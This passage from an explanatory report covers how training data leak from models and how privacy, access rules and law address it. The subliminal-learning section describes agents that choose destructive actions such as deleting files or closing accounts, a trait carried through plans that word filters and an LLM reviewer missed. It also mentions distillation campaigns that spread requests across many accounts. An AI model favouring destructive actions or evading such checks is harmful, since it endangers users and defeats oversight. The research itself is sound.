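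The effect usually requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, used a shared base model and found that number lists could also change how a student represents images. Their students picked up the topic of the teacher's preference more reliably than the preference itself. When asked which animal they loved, students of a teacher told to hate cats named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model.

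Related traits can shift as well. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald may raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald. In about 75% of 900 tests, some other trait increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did.

Researchers disagree about why students pick up a teacher's traits from its number lists. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal representations of tokens with and without an instruction to love cats, and found that the instruction shifts them in a roughly constant direction. Cancelling this shift while the teacher wrote its lists stopped students from picking up the trait, and adding the shift in place of the instruction made them pick it up again. The students had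 learned nearly the same shift from the lists.

This would explain why the base model matters. A different model represents cats in a different direction, so training it on the same number lists doesn't push it towards cats.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the training method. As they increased the number of added weights that LoRA trains, the effect first grew and then shrank, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended heavily on context. In one test, the student mentioned a wolf in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in about 50% of its answers if the test opened with the same instructions as the training examples, but in only 13% without them.

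The two accounts are compatible on the main facts. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, so their shift may explain how a trait passes to a student under the narrow conditions that Nief and colleagues describe. It is less clear how narrow those conditions are, because Cloud and colleagues reliably produced the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models.

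These experiments are not evidence that a list of numbers could transmit a patient's record, because the models passed on preferences, which take very little information to specify. Picking one animal out of 30 takes about 5 bits, while a random ten-digit phone number takes 33.

### Checking a dataset by reading it

Before releasing a synthetic dataset, a holder can search it for names and other sensitive text, and perhaps have people or another model read it. These checks can catch copied records, but an experiment in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) shows that they can also miss a lot.

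Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer destructive actions such as deleting files or closing accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that contained a word like "delete" or "remove" or named a destructive tool, and trained a fresh copy of Llama, the student, on the rest. Given ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student whose teacher preferred reversible actions scored 6.9%, so part of the increase came from learning to write short, decisive plans. Results varied widely between the three students they trained, from 8.8% to 59.8%.

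The researchers then had another model check all 1,200 remaining plans for any hint of destruction, and it removed one plan. New students trained on the rest chose destructive actions just as often, at 41.8%.

The filter may have passed on some of the information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so the set of surviving plans could reflect the teacher's habit even if each plan was harmless, and nobody could detect this by reading the plans one at a time. Filtering can't be the full explanation, however, because the habit also passed between larger models for which the filter kept most of the plans. The researchers could not identify what carried the habit.

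They also trained three students from a different model family, Qwen. These students chose destructive actions 25.5% of the time, up from 16.2%. However, this pair had no separate control, and one of the students scored well below the original model, so the result is weak evidence against the usual need for a shared base model.

A better check is to train a model on the dataset and test that model before releasing the dataset, as Mitchell and colleagues did. The holder should use the same base model that generated the data, since hidden traits are most likely to appear in that model. If that base model is public, outsiders can use it too. The test will find only what the holder thinks to look for, although Amjith and colleagues identified the trait of nearly every student model directly from the changes in its weights. To also check for private records, the holder must plant canaries before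 training the model that writes the synthetic data.

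## Training and access methods that limit leakage

Planting canaries measures how much a model leaks but doesn't reduce the leakage. To reduce it, a data holder can change the data before training, change how the model trains, edit the finished model, or keep outsiders from accessing it. Most of these methods protect records, and some also hide who was in the training set. Very few stop a capability from spreading, and those that do mostly work by making the model worse or keeping people from using it.

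### Removing copies from the training data

Models memorize repeated text much more readily than text they see once, so the easiest defence is deduplication, or removing repeated records before training. Lee and other researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model three times, once on a large web dataset and twice on versions deduplicated in different ways. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the models trained on deduplicated data produced a tenth as much memorized text when generating without a prompt. Another survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes similar retraining experiments by Kandpal and other researchers, in which deduplication made privacy attacks much less successful.

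Other tests found smaller gains from removing duplicates. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), an image generator reproduced 1,280 of its training images, and 986 after the researchers removed duplicates and retrained it. Pythia's developers also removed duplicates, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) found that this only slightly reduced the amount of extractable text, because the removal was too coarse.

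Deduplication requires a rule for what counts as a duplicate, and Carlini and colleagues point out that no rule catches every duplicate in a dataset of hundreds of gigabytes. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) studied the near-copies that such rules miss in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*. According to *Merlin* (2026), they found that a near-copy adds about 80% as much to memorization as an exact copy. Clinical notes contain many near-copies. Any two people's genomes, however, are so alike that a program that discarded near-copies would discard almost everyone's data. Nemecek and colleagues knew of no test of deduplication on genomic training data.

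Deduplication doesn't change how many passes a developer makes over the data. If a hospital makes five passes over a deduplicated dataset, the model still trains on every record five times. A record without copies can also affect the model enough for membership inference to detect it.

Many data holders also remove names, addresses and identification numbers before training. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces leakage from fine-tuned models but doesn't always eliminate it. The software that removes names can miss some, and a rare diagnosis in a small town may identify a patient even without a name. Neither kind of cleaning limits the capabilities a model gains from the data. A model trained on cleaned viral measurements learns the same relationships as one trained on the uncleaned data, and may learn them better.

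### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits leakage whatever attack the outsider uses. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains a particular record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

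P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε limits how much more likely one record can make any result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is a small allowance for results that break this limit, and developers usually set it far below one divided by the number of records.

If ε is 2 and δ is 0, what an attacker learns from the model can multiply the odds that a patient's record was in the training set by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who initially put the chance at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, would end with odds of at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

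The same limit protects the record's contents. A model trained without a random ten-digit phone number has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing it. If the number appears once in the training data, a privately trained model's chance is at most 7.4 in 10 billion.

For several records together, the limits add up. If k records all contain the same information, the combined limit is kε.

| Records with the same information | Combined ε | Highest probability a 1% suspicion can reach |
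|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 36% |
| 3 | 6 | 80% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 100 | 200 | Practically 100% |

With 100 records, the odds can grow by a factor of e^200, an 87-digit number, so the guarantee sets no practical limit. The figures in the table are upper bounds, and a real attacker may learn much less.

The choice of what counts as one record matters as much as ε. The family-practice patients in the study by Ronaghi and colleagues had 14 notes each on average. If a developer protected each note at ε = 2, the limit for a patient with 14 notes would be 28, which is too high to give meaningful protection. To protect the patient, the developer would have to treat all of that patient's notes as one record. Privacy loss also adds up across releases. By the simplest accounting, a hospital that trains a new model on the same patients every year at ε = 2 and publishes it reaches ε =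 10 after five years.

### Clipping and noise

The standard method of private training changes how the model learns from each batch of records. Ordinary training calculates how each record would adjust the weights and averages these adjustments. Private training first shrinks any adjustment that is longer than a fixed length C, which developers call clipping. It then adds random noise. For a batch of B records with adjustments g₁ to g_B, the model moves by

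(1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of an adjustment and the noise has a standard deviation of σC in every direction. If C is 1, an adjustment of length 5 shrinks to 1 and an adjustment of length 0.5 stays as it is. An unusual record that would have moved the model a long way can now move it no further than any other record, and the noise makes even that movement hard to detect.

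VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model from Google, shows how this works at scale. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives σ as about 0.61 and the batch size as about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A single sequence can push the model by at most C, and only in the few of the 100,000 training steps that include it, so noise of 0.61C hides it. If one sequence in 1,000 shares a pattern, about 500 of them can push in the same direction at every step, for a total of up to 500C, which the noise hardly affects.

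Clipping without noise is less demanding but gives no privacy guarantee. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested clipping with and without noise by planting email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models. With Llama 3.2 1B, clipping alone nearly eliminated extraction of secrets that appeared ten times, but every secret that appeared 50 times was still extracted. With Gemma 3 1B, clipping alone raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

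### Hiding individuals while teaching what they share

A private model has to learn patterns that many records share, or it would be useless. If thousands of patients develop a rash after taking a drug, a hospital wants the model to learn the connection without exposing any individual patient. This is a concern for biosecurity, because a dangerous capability may also consist of patterns shared across many records.

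Evo 2 improved on unseen viral sequences after further training, which supports this worry. Memorizing individual records could not fully explain the improvement, so at least part of it must have come from learning patterns shared by many viruses. The guarantee would not prevent a privately trained model from learning those patterns.

In practice, noise can prevent more learning than the privacy guarantee requires. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, making 15 passes over the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those it saw a total of 900 times. A model trained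 this way might not learn a capability that depends on a few dozen records.

The holder of hazardous data still shouldn't rely on this. GPT-2 is small, and arbitrary facts are harder to learn than relationships that recur in different forms. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in a Google blog post about the larger model, also titled *VaultGemma*, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Thousands of measurements of how mutations affect a virus are much closer to the second case.

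Private training protects against the hazard when a single record is dangerous by itself, such as a document with a complete method for making a weapon. The finished model is almost as unlikely to produce the method as a model that never saw it. But leaving the document out protects at least as well and has no downside, so private training is useful here mainly when the data holder doesn't know which of a million documents is the dangerous one.

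The protection from differential privacy depends on how the developer divides the data. VaultGemma's limit of ε = 2 applies to each sequence, and its developers split longer documents into several sequences. A document of 10,000 tokens would fill about ten sequences, for a combined ε of about 20. If other documents describe the same method in different words, the protection for that method is weaker still.

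A holder could choose a much larger unit, such as all the measurements of one virus or all the compounds of one drug company. This would hide the whole group, but the model would learn very little about that virus or from that company. In a joint project with ten companies, the model would learn hardly anything.

### The cost in accuracy

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compared its percentage of correct answers with those of Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and GPT-2, from 2019.

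| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers estimate that its overall performance is about five years behind that of models trained without privacy protection. The gap is largest on trivia, which requires facts that may appear in few documents. Part of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and methods rather than from privacy protection.

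Ramesh and colleagues checked how often private models get facts wrong when they write freely. They had VaultGemma write articles on science topics and compared its claims with the Wikipedia articles on those topics. The Wikipedia articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. For GPT-2 the figure was 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles did not yet exist when its training ended.

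They also fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on recent articles that included AI topics it couldn't have known about. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its score on those topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning raised it to only 33.8% at ε = 16. At ε = 8 the model scored 31.6%, so it had gained nothing measurable from the new articles. The private models also wrote false details in place of what they had failed to learn, which would be a serious fault in a model that drafts discharge summaries.

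In Noor and colleagues' experiment, private fine-tuning at ε = 5 stopped every extraction attempt. They planted 800 secrets, each appearing between 1 and 50 times, in three training runs for each of four models. With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B leaked 64% of the secrets that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. With private fine-tuning, none of the 9,600 attempts across the four models succeeded, nor did drawing ten random samples per secret. This protection is much stronger than the formal guarantee, which weakens to ε = 250 for a secret that appears 50 times.

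But the models had also learned much less, which may explain some of the protection. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gives about 33%, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%. Gemma 2 2B did best, falling from 87% to 74%, while VaultGemma fell from 54% to 32%, no better than guessing. A careful developer could probably get better accuracy at the same ε, because private training works best with very large batches and Noor and colleagues used batches of 64.

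In the same experiment, when the researchers fine-tuned VaultGemma in the ordinary way, it leaked 46% of the secrets that appeared 50 times. Its privacy guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on, so a hospital that adapts it to patient files has to protect those files separately.

### Repeated secrets, relatives and poisoned data

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result with about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B.

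The two results are compatible, because most passages in a random sample have few copies and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether their passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they had no control passages to show how many the model would have completed without having trained on them. Still, it completed the second half of a long, random-looking code, which it couldn't have inferred from general patterns. Popular web text can recur far more than 50 times, which may be why repetition led to memorization despite the noise in VaultGemma but not in Noor and colleagues' experiment.

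Data holders can measure this for their own data by planting several copies of each canary. Mitchell and colleagues recommend artificial canaries because repeating a real patient's record would increase that patient's risk.

The guarantee is weaker when relatives are in the same training data. Private training limits what a model reveals because of one person's genome, but close relatives share long stretches of DNA. If four members of a family take part in a study at ε = 2 each, the limit for the DNA they share is 8, and a 1% suspicion about the family could rise to 97%. Nemecek and colleagues cite work by Almadhoun and others showing that such correlations degrade privacy methods designed for independent records. They also cite a case in which differential privacy weakened but did not stop a membership attack on models of genetic mutations.

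In June 2026, Al Mamun and colleagues reported that their poisoning attack could extract a secret nine-digit identity number despite private training. The training stopped the poisoned model from writing out the number, but the researchers then used the model's errors on a list of candidate numbers to work out which one it had trained on. In some settings, the real number ranked first.

Those settings had almost no noise. In the researchers' results, the secret ranked first only where ε was infinite, which means the training gave no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, the strictest setting they tested, it was only among the top 100 candidates. Its score there was below the average for the false numbers, so there were probably not many more than 100 candidates, and being in the top 100 reveals very little.

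The attacker in this test also had unusual powers. They could change the training objective, knew the format of the secret, and could obtain the model's exact error on any text they chose. The researchers tested only one secret in one small model, GPT-2. Their conclusion that standard private training doesn't protect against the attack is therefore too strong. They are right that protection made the model much worse. Its error on new text rose from about 0.7 with almost no noise to 4.8 at ε = 10, so the developer of a model that small had to choose between privacy and usefulness.

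### Votes and artificial data

A data holder can publish what a model has learned without publishing the model itself by adding random noise to the model's labels instead of to its training. The best-known method is PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), which Papernot and other researchers introduced in 2016. The holder divides the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. For each item in a public dataset, the teachers vote on a label, and a program adds random noise to the vote counts and picks the label with the highest count. The holder then trains a student model on the public items and the chosen labels, and releases only the student.

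Each private record is used to train only one teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If 250 teachers vote 200 to 50 that a compound is toxic, the vote without a particular record might have been 199 to 51. Typical noise of 20 votes hides that difference without changing the winner. If the vote were 126 to 124, the noise might reverse the result and give the student a wrong label, but nobody could tell which way one record had changed the vote.

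Each label uses up some privacy. Changing one teacher's vote lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so with the most common kind of noise at a scale of 20 votes, a label uses up at most ε = 2/20 = 0.1. Simply adding these amounts gives a total of ε = 2 for 20 labels. More careful accounting gives a smaller total when the teachers agree strongly, which makes thousands of labels possible on easy tasks, but labels for hard cases still use up a lot of privacy.

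PATE also needs a lot of data. A hospital that divided 5,000 records among 250 teachers would have 20 records for each. The 11 drug companies in Guha's trial couldn't simply have added this kind of noise to their labels, because noise of 20 votes would outweigh their 11 votes. Where PATE works, it protects records and membership by publishing the majority view, but that view is what someone needs to copy a capability.

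Synthetic datasets can carry the same guarantee. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues wrote a practical guide to making them, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (first released in December 2025). They call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data are private just because no record in them is real.

For text, the guide recommends training the generator with clipping and noise if the holder has enough data and computing power. Other methods use an existing model without retraining it, which takes less computing power. For tables, the usual approach is to choose some important statistics, measure them with noise, and build an artificial table that matches the results. The holder can publish any amount of a private generator's output without weakening the guarantee, as long as they don't use the original records again. With an ordinary generator, the risk grows as the holder publishes more.

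The guide also recommends testing the dataset with attacks before releasing it, since a programming mistake can void the privacy guarantee, and tracking where the data go afterwards. Its stated aim is to preserve the overall trends in the original data while hiding individuals, which could make available datasets that were withheld over privacy concerns. This is useful for clinical notes, but with viral measurements the overall trends may be what the holder wanted to restrict.

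### Removing data from a finished model

After training, a holder may find that a dataset contained files it should not have, or a patient may withdraw consent. Unlearning attempts to remove the influence of such data from the trained model. Retraining without the data is the dependable method, but for a large model it can cost as much as the original training. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to do badly on the unwanted material while keeping its other abilities.

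Studies generally find that unlearning methods that need less computation often suppress knowledge without erasing it. A model may fail every question about the removed subject, then recover much of the suppressed knowledge after a little more training. These methods can therefore be useful against someone who can only query the model, but they offer little protection against someone who has the weights.

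Fully retraining a model without the restricted records removes them, and the evidence that they were used in training, from the new model. It can't change copies of the old model, student models that learned from it, or labels it has already produced. Someone who has both versions can also compare them for signs of the removed data. Even if retraining removes a capability completely, an outsider with similar data can restore it by training the model again, as researchers did with the viruses that Evo 2's developers had left out of its training data.

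### Keeping the model inside a secure environment

The remaining option is to keep the trained model where the data are. A trusted research environment is a secured computer system where approved users work on data that they cannot take out. A researcher applies with a description of the project, logs in remotely, and analyses the data on the environment's computers. The system blocks downloads and usually access to the open internet. Anything the researcher wants to take away, such as a table or chart, goes to a holding area where trained staff or a program checks it.

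A model kept inside the environment can leak as much as any other without exposing records to the public. Approved users can still see any records it leaks, so the operator has to rely on vetting, contracts and logs to manage that risk. Outsiders see only the outputs that pass the checks, and how much those can leak depends on their type.

| Output | Records and facts about them | Capability |
|---|---|---|
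| Summary table | Small counts can single someone out, and detailed genetic statistics can reveal who took part | Usually little |
| Chart | A scatter plot may show one point for every patient | Usually little |
| Predictions for public items | Membership tests may work on items that are also in the private data | A student model can learn from them |
| Trained weights | Whatever the model memorized, with no limit on attempts to extract it | All of it |

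Checkers have long experience with tables, and they commonly withhold any count below a threshold such as ten. This rule can fail when two tables overlap. Suppose one table reports 31 patients with HIV at a clinic, and another reports 30 among the patients under 90. Both counts are above the threshold, but if the clinic has only one patient aged 90 or over, anyone who compares the tables learns that patient's diagnosis. Checkers therefore have to remember what earlier projects released, including those of other researchers.

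Some genetic databases let outsiders ask only whether anyone in the collection carries a certain variant, but even these yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot. Nemecek and colleagues cite research by Ayoz and others, who reconstructed parts of genomes from such services. An operator can add noise to the answers, as in differential privacy, or limit the number of questions, but both make the service less useful to honest researchers.

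Nobody can tell by reading a model's weights whether it has stored restricted records. A dishonest researcher could deliberately train a model to store them, then ask to take it out as an ordinary result. The operator can run extraction and membership tests first, but passing them doesn't prove that the model holds no restricted data. Private training would give the operator a better reason to approve the release, if the operator's own software did the training and the researcher couldn't switch off the noise it adds.

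Predictions are easier to inspect, but it is harder to judge whether they are safe to release. A checker responsible for protecting patients could correctly approve a table of 300,000 predictions for public compounds, because it contains no patient data or private measurements. A stranger could still train a model on that table. An environment that holds hazardous or commercially valuable data therefore needs a second check on how much another model could learn from an output. Its operator might release only the few predictions that a project needs, and track the total released across projects so that nobody can assemble the full table from small requests.

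## Rules that treat a trained model as a copy of its data

The operator of a secure environment can decide what people take out of it, but only if they have agreed to its terms. Authorities that restrict data have therefore had to decide whether a restriction also covers a model trained on the data, the model's outputs, and any student model trained on those outputs. Their answers differ, partly because they protect different things.

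### NIH's rule for models trained on genomes

In March 2025, NIH decided that generative models trained on its controlled-access genomes, and the models' weights, count as "data derivatives". Researchers may train such models if NIH has approved the use, but may share them only with collaborators who also have approval. They must delete the models when the project closes, so a researcher who wants to keep using one has to renew the project.

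NIH doesn't have to show that a model leaks before applying this rule, so the rule treats a model that has memorized nothing the same as one that reproduces its training data. This makes the rule easy to apply, but it hinders science. Other researchers can't check a published result by running the model unless they also get approval, and nobody can run it after the project ends.

The rule also has a gap, because it names only generative models. A model that predicts disease from a genome isn't obviously generative, but membership attacks also work on predictive models, as Krüger and colleagues found with drug compounds.

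Two months later, NIH called the restriction a temporary pause and asked the public how large the risk was and which safeguards might reduce it (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). NIH restricted the models before gathering evidence, which is defensible for genomic data because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

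In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy that would require access controls for 11 kinds of human data, including genomes, health records and images of the face (NIH, 2025). The draft has no rule for trained models, but it does cover imputation servers, which are similar. An imputation server fills in the untested parts of a person's genome by comparing it with a panel of fully sequenced genomes. A user sends in a partial genome and gets back a fuller one without seeing the panel, much as a customer queries a model without holding its weights. NIH does not currently let researchers build their own servers from controlled-access genomes. The draft would allow this if a federal agency funds or runs the server and the operator protects the panel against known attacks.

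In comments to NIH on the draft, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genomic data, asked whether researchers may train models on controlled data and when they may share the results. The American Society of Human Genetics wanted rules on when AI systems may be trained on such data. It also wanted NIH to announce penalties for misuse, possibly including a ban on future funding.

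Other researchers objected to the burden of controlling the data itself. The Endocrine Society warned that secure environments are expensive and may not run a team's custom software. Valerie Arboleda, a physician and scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote that patients with rare diseases often want their data shared and dislike the barriers meant to protect them. These objections also apply to the rule for models, because if a model can't leave a secure environment, everyone who needs it must work there. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) urged NIH to support AI development within controlled environments so that other researchers can reproduce the work.

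The 2025 limits apply until NIH issues its promised guidance on sharing models. Under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (April 2026), developers, who build and maintain the systems that hold the data, may not pass on or sell data derivatives and must destroy them when the work ends. If a developer breaches the terms, NIH can cut off access immediately and ask a court for an injunction. But these terms are part of an agreement that a stranger who downloads a leaked model has not signed.

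### Two British alternatives

UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, researchers own the models they train and may give them to third parties, including the weights. They must also return the weights to UK Biobank, which can offer them to other researchers. But if a model could retrieve participants' data or generate an equivalent, even a synthetic one, UK Biobank treats sharing it as giving direct access to the data, which it forbids.

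UK Biobank's rule is more precise than NIH's, and it lets researchers share a harmless disease predictor. But the researcher who wants to share a model has to judge whether it can leak data, and failed extraction attempts are weak evidence that it can't. The rule also refers to participants' data, so a model that reveals only who took part might be allowed. That matters little for UK Biobank but would matter for a rare-disease registry that copied the rule.

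Genomics England, which runs a secure environment for patients' genomes, keeps every trained model inside that environment. Its *Current ruleset on the subject of trained Machine Learning models* allows researchers to take out test results and suitable model outputs after a check. Genomics England won't approve a project whose aim is to train and export a model, though it is reviewing the policy.

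The same disease predictor could therefore be shared with anyone under UK Biobank's rule but could never leave Genomics England. The three organizations hold similar data, so their rules differ mostly because of how much proof of safety each one requires and whom it trusts to provide it.

### Restricting pathogen data by level

For pathogen data, the main concern is what a model trained on it could do. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by what a model could learn from it.

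| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and limits on the amount each user can download |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users with hardware keys |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, with work in a secure environment |
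| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand, with closer monitoring in a secure environment |

The rules would cover only new data, since existing data are already public. They would also apply to private companies, unlike many US research rules, which bind only institutions that accept government grants. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the definitions. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal, two protections that Bloomfield and colleagues find missing in NIH's handling of genomic data.

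The proposal also covers trained models. When researchers train a model on high-hazard data inside a secure environment, Bloomfield and colleagues want the operator to guard against extraction of the training data and bar the export of raw weights. Checkers would also block outputs such as dangerous sequences or step-by-step protocols. Bloomfield and colleagues in effect accept that controlling the data is not enough without controlling the models trained on them. They leave some room for exceptions by describing safety tests that a model would have to pass before it could leave the environment.

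They argue that data controls would make other models safer to release. A developer could publish a model's weights with less concern if access were restricted to the data that could restore a capability the developer left out. On this view, a few models need tight control so that many others can be open.

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic reply, points out that somebody must first decide that the outbreak is serious enough. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using early studies of the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Measurements of how its mutations affected infection might have fallen under level 3 or 4, in which case an expert panel would have had to release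 them while the scale of the threat was still unclear.

An automatic exception could solve part of this, for example by opening all data on a virus once it has infected a set number of people. But models trained on those data would also be open, and nobody could restrict them again when the outbreak ended.

### Managing access to biological tools

NTI sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at level 1, which anyone may download. Level 4 includes a model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory measurements of what different variants do. NTI treats new experimental data as a reason to raise a tool's level, so a model's level partly reflects how sensitive its data is.

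The checks also depend on the kind of access. Someone who wants the weights of a level 4 model must show that a specific project needs them, which the developer might confirm from grant documents or with a colleague. Someone who only wants to query the model needs a legitimate reason and a verified identity. At every level above the first, query access requires only the checks for full access one level down. Recipients of weights at levels 3 and 4 may not pass them on.

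NTI also recognizes that controls on models depend on controls on data. Anyone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model, so hiding the weights achieves little if the code and data are public and training takes little computing power.

The lighter checks for queries depend on the host noticing misuse. NTI suggests watching for unusual numbers or patterns of requests, but in the campaigns against Claude, distillers spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Verifying users' identities would make that harder. The framework's licence terms cover passing on the tool itself, but not training a new model on its predictions.

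Several people NTI interviewed worried that the checks would favour well-known institutions over newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South. A publication record and an institutional email address are easy to verify, but a capable scientist may have neither.

### When European law treats a model as personal data

Unlike NIH's agreements, which bind the people who sign them, European data protection law can bind anyone who handles personal data within its scope, including a company that obtained a model from somebody else. Whether the law applies to such a company can therefore depend on whether the model's weights are themselves personal data.

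In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so merely holding one does not count as processing such data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, disagreed in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case.

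A model counts as anonymous only if the probability that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. The probability that a user could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A developer can support its case with records of how it chose and cleaned the data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood attacks. The attacks the Board mentions include membership inference and text extraction. The Board also expects a regulator to consider who can access the model, so an internal model might need less testing than one whose weights are public.

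The same weights could then be anonymous inside a hospital and personal data on the open internet. If thieves steal the model, the hospital's earlier assessment no longer applies. The status could also change without any theft, because a better attack published five years later might extract names from a model that passed every test at release.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully, the Board says regulators can order it to erase the data or even the model. But if the model is anonymous, data protection law does not apply to its later use, and the earlier violation does not by itself make that use unlawful. That law therefore does not stop a capability learned from patients' records from spreading, as long as the model does not reveal the records.

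### Why courts in Munich and London disagreed

Under copyright law, the question is whether a model contains a copy of a particular work. Two courts ruled on this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and decided that texts so long and complex could not have matched by chance. It concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics and that this was legally a reproduction. Although the lyrics existed only as numbers spread through the weights, they still counted as copies, because European law covers copies in any form and people could retrieve the lyrics with a prompt. The court also held that Germany's exception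 for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it covers copying for analysis and not lasting storage in a model.

The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that such a file must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that Stable Diffusion's weights had never stored the photographs.

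The courts had different evidence. GEMA could show that the model output the lyrics. Getty did not try to prove that the weights held its photographs, but argued that a model could be an infringing copy if making it had involved copying. The London judge rejected that argument, but her reasoning leaves open what would happen if a claimant showed that a model had memorized a photograph.

The two courts also applied different laws. The Munich court asked whether the model reproduced the lyrics. The London court considered a narrower question about importing and distributing an article made abroad, because Getty had dropped its claim about the training.

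OpenAI disagreed with the Munich judgment, which was open to appeal. In December 2025, the High Court in London gave Getty permission to appeal on whether the model was an infringing copy.

Even the Munich approach would protect only some restricted data. A copyright holder would need to show that the model can reproduce a particular work, as the book experiments did for *Harry Potter*, and that is much harder for an obscure document. Copyright also protects how an author expresses facts, not the facts themselves, so a drug company could not use it to reclaim its toxicity measurements from a rival's model.

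### Orders to delete models

US regulators have sometimes avoided the question of what a model's weights contain. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has required several companies to delete models because the companies built them with data they should not have collected or used.

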